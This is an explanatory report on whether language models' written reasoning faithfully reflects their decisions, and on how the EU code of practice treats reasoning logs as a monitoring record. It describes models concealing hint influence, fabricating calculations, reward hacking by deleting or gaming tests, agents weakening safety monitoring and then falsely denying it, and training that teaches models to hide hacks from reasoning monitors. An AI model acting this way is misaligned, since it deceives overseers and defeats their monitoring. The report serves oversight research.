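The table leaves out a sixth type of hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, because it rarely changed an answer.

The word search and the stricter judge differ most on the professor's suggestion. A text might read "The professor suggests C, but I should check this independently" and then argue for C. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, even though the text denies the influence. The stricter judge is more useful because an overseer needs to know what the model relied on. But nobody checked either procedure against human labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

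Models were generally more open about rule-breaking than about social pressure, which is more reassuring for someone looking for cheating than for a hospital. A doctor who tells a chatbot "I suspect pneumonia" before asking for a diagnosis is giving it a hint much like the professor's, and the main judge found that models acknowledged such hints only about half the time.

Where the model acknowledges the hint also matters. Reasoning models usually write a long reasoning text, then a shorter answer for the user. In a rougher word search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models hardly ever acknowledge the hint only in the answer. A customer who reads just the answer can therefore miss an influence that appears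 in the reasoning, and so can an auditor if the company didn't store the reasoning.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Critics can object that planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again, so that one correct answer was "yes" and the other was "no".

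The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the sample they show, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the sample for that question, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw it alone, but the model can't have been applying one consistent rule.

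To find such cases systematically, Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On similar questions, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

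OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Claude's low rate doesn't contradict the finding that it left out about three-quarters of the hints that changed its answer. The hint experiment counts only answers that a known influence changed, while this one counts every pair, and most pairs probably involve no strong bias.

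In many flagged pairs, the models altered the facts to fit the answer, for example by giving a film different release dates in the two questions. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may instead affect which facts a model recalls, with the model then reasoning honestly from those facts. They found that the model's internal state partly reveals the bias before the reasoning begins, which counts against this explanation, but they don't consider the matter settled. Either way, the written reasoning is incomplete for an overseer, because it doesn't mention that the order of the names affected the answer.

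Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but went on to invent reasons for a "yes" or "no" under the larger one.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in models' solutions to hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes reached a correct result through a plainly illogical step and presented the solution as a rigorous proof. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, the model classified it as illogical.

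Organisations could easily adopt the reversed-question test, which doesn't require access to a model's internals. A bank could ask a model whether applicant A is a higher risk than applicant B, then swap the names. If the model answers "yes" both times, at least one of its explanations is wrong.

### Tracing the computation

All these experiments infer what happened inside a model from its outputs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to observe the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Their tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output. It takes four stages:

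1. Train a replacement for the parts of the network that process each token. The replacement consists of 30 million units, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.
2. Run the prompt through this replacement model, using the original's attention weights and adding correction terms wherever the two models differ.
3. Calculate how strongly the active units affect one another and the output, remove the weak connections, and group units with similar meanings by hand.
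4. Suppress or strengthen a group of units in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

(Lindsey and colleagues call the units "features", but they are parts of the model, not items of its input.)

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel routes. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a total near 92. The other computes the exact last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school (adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens), which did not appear in the graph.

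A likely reason is that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it developed its own method of adding during training, without anyone describing it. The model's explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought. It is still a reason for caution, because people often ask a chatbot to justify an answer it has already given.

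Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that the model wrote before answering. An easy problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64. A harder one required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't readily calculate. The model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph.

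The researchers then added a hint to the harder problem, saying that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the units for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the output moved away from 0.8.

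A simpler check, changing the number in the hint, supported the same conclusion. In the harder problem the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number, while in the easy problem the model always found the correct root. Anyone who can edit the prompt could have run this check, and it shows that the hint determined the answer to the harder problem. The graph also shows how the hint did so, and that the model made up a step in its written working to fit the hinted answer.

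Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test every finding by intervening on the original model. In the cosine example, the researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find, which an auditor often won't have.

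Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model drew on the hint, because they take the attention weights as given. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a newer method that could fill this gap. It identifies the signals that cause attention between two tokens, and it needs no replacement model. For now, an overseer can treat a successful trace as strong evidence about one answer, but can't expect to get a trace on demand.

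### Do hint tests exaggerate?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiment mistakes omission for unfaithfulness. A language model does many things at once, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits the professor may still accurately describe other parts of the process. They claim only that an omission doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, not that all written reasoning is faithful.

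They first repeated the usual experiment with three fairly small models, which classed at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same texts. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. In another, they retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the texts they could test.

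This shows that the texts had some influence on the answers. But both tests measure only whether the text influenced the answer, not whether it accurately described what influenced the answer. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for C, and the model then answers C because of that argument, the text passes both tests, even though a reader would not know that the hint had produced the argument.

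#### Asking more than once

Zaman and Srivastava next asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that had switched to the hinted answer. If there are n of these and c mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint came from a professor, this probability was close to 90% with 16 responses for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in tags or in visual markers beside the answer, extra responses made little difference for any of the three.

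Zaman and Srivastava take the rising figures as a sign that the reasoning was often incomplete rather than unfaithful. The rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the formula rises with k whenever any response mentions the hint. If 2 responses out of 10 mention it, the probability of seeing a mention is 20% with one response and 78% with five, even if the other eight are misleading. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random variation would have produced similar growth for every type of hint. But if models almost never mention the tags, the curve for tags will stay flat regardless of why they omit them.

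The result suggests that overseers would benefit from running the same case 16 times and reading all the reasoning. They normally read one log, which may well omit the influence. Reading all 16 could reveal a possible cause, which they can then test by removing it from the prompt.

#### Through the text or around it

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

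direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

Suppose p is 0.10 for the plain question with its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises p to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote under its influence raises p from 0.10 to 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning never mentions the hint.

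With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when tags revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a visual marker. Some of the reasoning texts state the answer before they end, which could account for part of the indirect effect, because a model that reads "the answer is C" will probably repeat it. Even so, this is good evidence that written reasoning is not always a justification added after the decision.

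By Zaman and Srivastava's own count, only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found 31% of the real mentions. They repeated their first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The disagreement is partly about whether the reasoning must name what moved the answer or only contribute to it. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that reasoning that fails the hint test has often still contributed to the answer. But reasoning that omits the hint fails to name what moved the answer, whether we call it incomplete or unfaithful. A rejected applicant or a patient's doctor usually needs to know what moved the answer.

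### Research that depends on written reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that many researchers make the stronger claim without testing it. They collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on the written reasoning as an explanation. In 217 papers, a central claim would fail if the reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation. Of these, 186 used the reasoning in their methods, for instance to diagnose the model's errors, and 31 relied on it for safety or oversight. Another 152 only presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation.

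The share was higher in medicine, where 14 of 35 papers treated written reasoning as a way to interpret the model, and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, where 14 of 37 did. In law and finance, 3 of 13 did. Barez and colleagues also checked the papers in these fields by hand, but the samples are small and cover only what researchers write, not what hospitals or banks do. An earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the overall share at about 25%.

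The current version answers Zaman and Srivastava briefly. It grants that hint tests can overstate the problem but says that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk. It also includes a table of what people may still conclude when reasoning fails in a particular way, which is more useful to an overseer than a general warning:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What the reasoning is still good for |
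|---|---|---|---|
| A bias in the prompt decides the answer, and the text argues for it on other grounds | The cosine made to fit the hint | Add hints or reorder the options | Nothing as an account of the decision; it is actively misleading |
| The text contains an error that the model corrects without saying so | A triangle's side is 16 in one line and 13 in the next | Read the text closely | Partly useful, because the answer is right but the stated route to it may be wrong |
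| The model uses an internal shortcut that the text leaves out | Adding 36 and 59 by two parallel routes | Examine the model's internals | Useful if someone validates it, because it is incomplete rather than false |

The table shows that some failures matter more than others, but its verdicts are too neat. Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest that reasoning that omits a hint can still be a real step towards the answer, so "actively misleading" fits the invented cosine but not necessarily every case where the reasoning omits a hint. The verdict in the last row is too lenient, since the model's claim that it had carried the 1 was false, not just incomplete. An overseer with a single log can spot a silent correction by reading it, but would have to run the tests in the third column to tell whether any other row applies.

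Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness as a standard for models, even though people rationalise their decisions too. They argue that in critical fields we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, but we often accept a model's reasoning without any such check. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to write reasoning that doesn't reflect what drives its behaviour.

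Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. If a medical model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data but justifies it with correct textbook knowledge, a doctor can check the justification against the patient's test results without knowing how the model reached the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues accept this use but warn that it may encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. A model that copied the wrong case could produce an equally fluent justification.

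A hospital could measure the danger by giving the model its own past referrals, with and without the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis, and counting how often the model's diagnosis changes to match the suspicion. It could then read the model's reasoning in those cases to see how often staff could have noticed the influence from the text alone.

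## Reasoning logs as a monitoring record under the EU code of practice

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal misconduct even if it omits some of what influenced the model's answer. If a software agent writes "I could make this test pass by deleting it" and then deletes the test, a reader can see the problem without a complete explanation of the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, treats chain of thought mainly as something to monitor in this way.

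### What the code says about reasoning

The code's safety and security chapter is for companies whose models are powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the AI Act. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions reasoning in several places.

Under Measure 5.1, companies that sign the code commit to appropriate safety mitigations. Two of the measure's examples concern reasoning: filtering out training data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", and using emerging techniques to gain transparency into a model's reasoning. Because these are only examples, a company could choose other mitigations and still follow the code.

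A company must give a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.5, the report must include information that helps the office judge whether mitigations work, for example that a model's chain of thought has become less legible to humans. The office may let a company deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, but the company must still provide this information on time in an interim report.

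Legibility is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because a model can write clear English about a programming problem and omit that it cheated. The chapter comes closest to requiring faithfulness in its glossary, which defines what makes an evaluation accurate. One suggested way to show accuracy is to use reasoning traces that are legible and representative of the model's "inner workings". The chapter doesn't specify how to test whether the traces are representative.

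### Legal status and enforcement

Signing the code is voluntary, though companies must comply with the AI Act either way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Meta announced it would not sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

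The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

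Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

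### Three records of the same event

An official investigating an incident like these needs to know what the agent did and, if possible, why. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a server, and the agent switches off a monitoring program that was using a lot of memory. The official could find three records of this, which are easy to confuse.

| Record | What it might contain | What produced it | What it supports |
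|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | "The monitor uses a lot of memory, so stopping it would help" | The model, before it acted | The model wrote a step that led towards the action |
| Action log | A command to stop the monitor at 14:02 | The software that carries out the agent's commands | The agent stopped the monitor |
| Later account | "I didn't change any monitoring settings" | The model, when someone asked | Only that the model gave this answer |

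The action log is the best evidence of what happened, provided the agent can't edit it, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted, which the reasoning text may do. The agent's later account is the weakest evidence of the three because the agent writes it after the event, as Claude did when it falsely described how it had added 36 and 59. In October 2026 ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so.

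An investigator who has only the later account should treat it as a lead to check. Calling all three records "the AI's logs" hides this difference and could let a company answer a request for logs with the least useful one.

### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act's own rule on logs, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

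Other articles require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties along with other high-risk rules (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

Article 12 doesn't mention chain of thought. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications could record the time, the application, the model version and the recommendation, and would have a good argument that this was enough. Storing the reasoning would still be wise, because the bank may not get the same text by running the model again.

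The code sets longer retention periods for other records. Companies that sign it commit to analysing the root cause of each serious incident, using the model's inputs and outputs, and to keeping records of the analysis for at least five years. They also commit to keeping descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after its release. Neither commitment covers the reasoning behind an ordinary loan refusal.

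### Raw reasoning or a summary

Deployers can store only the text they receive, and developers don't always release the raw reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that summaries had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning in Google AI Studio. One of them had often learned from the full reasoning that the model had misunderstood a requirement or failed to process a document.

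A summary is a post-hoc explanation of the reasoning, so its faithfulness is in question too. If a summary doesn't mention a doctor's suggested diagnosis, the hospital can't tell whether the diagnosis was missing from the model's reasoning or only from the summary. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem because it can keep everything the model writes.

Independent evaluators should see more than deployers do. Under the code, companies give an adequate number of them free access to the chains of thought of a model's most capable version on the market and its version with the fewest safety mitigations. Models about as safe as one already assessed are exempt. Teams carrying out formal evaluations can also get access to a model's internal activations where appropriate.

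The AI Office receives much less by default. A company's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but the code doesn't explicitly require these to contain raw reasoning. If a model cheated in one out of every 20 runs, five random samples would contain no cheating 77% of the time (0.95⁵ = 0.77). The company must also supply any runs that are important for understanding a risk, but it decides which ones qualify. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it should ask for the raw reasoning at the same time.

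### Why hard tasks leave written traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives the main argument for monitoring reasoning despite its gaps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves up through them as the model produces each token. The model has to write something down and read it back to use a result from the top layer in a calculation that starts at the bottom. On a hard enough task, it therefore has to use the written text as working memory.

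A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a task takes n steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and each of the model's L layers can perform at most one step. The model then has to write down at least this many intermediate results:

⌈n / L⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 28 layers needs at least three written results for a task of 100 steps, but none for a task of 20.

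Experiments support the general idea. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a Google DeepMind study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that chain of thought is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. This helps explain why monitoring can be useful despite the poor results of many hint experiments. If the argument is right, a model needs written reasoning to plan a long cyberattack, though not to copy an answer suggested by a professor.

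OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested this kind of monitoring on agents that write software. A second language model read the agent's reasoning and looked for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. For example, an agent might detect the test and print the expected answer. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitor could also be a weaker model than the agent, which matters because no human team could read all the logs.

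Barez and colleagues, who criticize the use of chain of thought as an explanation, still recommend that people keep using it for monitoring. They advise against treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

### Easy tasks and short decisions

The argument doesn't apply to tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, such as the easy science questions in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. Many of the decisions regulators worry about are similar, because a language model can refuse a loan or flag a scan with a single word, and any reasoning it writes first may be optional.

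A deployer can test for this by running past cases with the reasoning switched off. If the model does just as well, the deployer can't assume the computation had to happen in the written steps. The steps may still have influenced the answers, as they did on Lanham and colleagues' logic questions, but the deployer would need separate evidence of that.

Misconduct can also be an easy part of a hard task. An agent may need pages of reasoning to repair a large program but hardly any to delete a test that keeps failing. If the argument holds, the log will contain some reasoning about the repair, but it may not mention the deleted test. The argument is strongest for misconduct that is itself difficult and takes many steps, such as a long deception that has to stay consistent.

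A model may use its written reasoning to reach an answer and still misdescribe how it did so. Claude used an invented cosine value to reach its answer, but it had not calculated that value as it claimed. A monitor could have caught this only by noticing the hint or redoing the arithmetic.

Newer designs may weaken the argument further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. Such a model generally passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. If the 28-layer model in the example went through its layers four times, it could perform 112 steps without writing anything, so the 100-step task would no longer require written reasoning. Companies should disclose this kind of change under Measure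 7.5, even if the text the model writes remains easy to read.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this than any other current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark, CoTControl, didn't exist yet. A high score gives an overseer less reason to assume that a model couldn't hide anything in its reasoning, though it doesn't mean that the model does.

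### Google's accidental experiment

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. During training, software scores each attempt at a task, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any product.

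In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google reports these changes over the course of the run:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone monitoring this run by searching for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking while it was getting worse. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have increased from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fallen only from 89 to 80.

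This could happen without the model planning to hide anything. If two attempts both hack but only one includes reasoning about the hack, penalising that reasoning favours the other attempt, and training makes attempts of that kind more common.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, so the penalty could no longer apply to it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, because the comparison works like an intervention test on the training process. The exact percentages may differ in a full-sized model.

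Filtering training data, which Measure 5.1 gives as an example, wouldn't have prevented this problem, because the penalty caused it, not the data. The reasoning could also have stayed legible throughout, so a company that reported only on legibility would have had nothing to disclose.

### Quiet logs and incriminating logs

An overseer can use Google's figures to estimate how much a log should change their mind. Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks and hacks 100 of them, and a monitor flags every log that discusses hacking but also wrongly flags 2% of the logs from the 900 honest tasks. The 100 hacks and the 2% are invented, but the shares of silent hacks in the table come from the start and end of Google's run.

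| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks with a flagged log | 89 | 64 |
| Hacks with a quiet log | 11 | 36 |
| Honest tasks with a flagged log | 18 | 18 |
| Honest tasks with a quiet log | 882 | 882 |
| Chance that a flagged log comes from a hack | 83% | 78% |
| Chance that a quiet log comes from a hack | About 1 in 80 | About 1 in 25 |

The penalty hardly changes how informative a flag is. A flag still raises the chance of a hack from 10% to around 80%, which easily justifies an investigation. But the penalty triples the chance that an unflagged log comes from a run with a hack, and nothing in the log shows this increase.

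A log flagged for cheating is stronger evidence than an unflagged one, because a model rarely has a reason to write about cheating on a task it is doing honestly. If a log doesn't mention cheating, the model may have behaved well, but it may also have cheated without needing to write out the steps, left the cheating out, or learned in training not to mention it. If the overseer sees only a summary, the summary may have omitted the relevant sentence.

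A reasoning log that suggests misconduct doesn't prove it either. A model may generate text about deleting a test and then leave the test in place, so the overseer still has to check the action log. But a false alarm takes only the time needed to check it, whereas false reassurance can end an investigation early. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system misclassifies a cyclist as a static sign while the car outputs written reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the fault in the wrong place.

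In practice, an overseer can't fill in the table from reasoning logs alone, because they don't show the share of silent hacks. Developers can estimate that share on tasks where the solution itself reveals a hack, by counting how often the reasoning doesn't mention it. Without that estimate, a monitor finding nothing in a million logs is weak evidence that the model didn't hack.

### Training against reasoning

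These results give developers a reason to keep rewards and penalties away from the reasoning text. OpenAI's researchers had already reached a similar view in *CoT Monitoring*, although they found that a small amount of training with the monitor's verdict in the reward made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. The researchers advised developers to avoid strong pressure on the reasoning, even if that meant giving up some of the improvement.

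Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this into a general rule. Developers should train a model on its final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because training on the signal teaches the model to defeat it. The rule is sensible for reasoning logs that someone intends to rely on, but less compelling for short decisions, where the log may not have been a reliable signal even before training.

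A policy also doesn't prevent mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' reasoning more than once. The post warns that this may have given a misleading picture of how current models behave, and that later models could inherit the problem if their training starts from earlier models' reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning. That limits the damage to the company's safety argument but doesn't help a customer who relies on the logs.

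The code already gives the AI Office grounds to ask about this. Under Measure 7.3, companies commit to describing the limitations of their safety mitigations, and the measure's example is training on undesirable behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify. The office could ask whether any reward or penalty was computed with access to the reasoning text, for how much of the training, and how the share of silent hacks changed.
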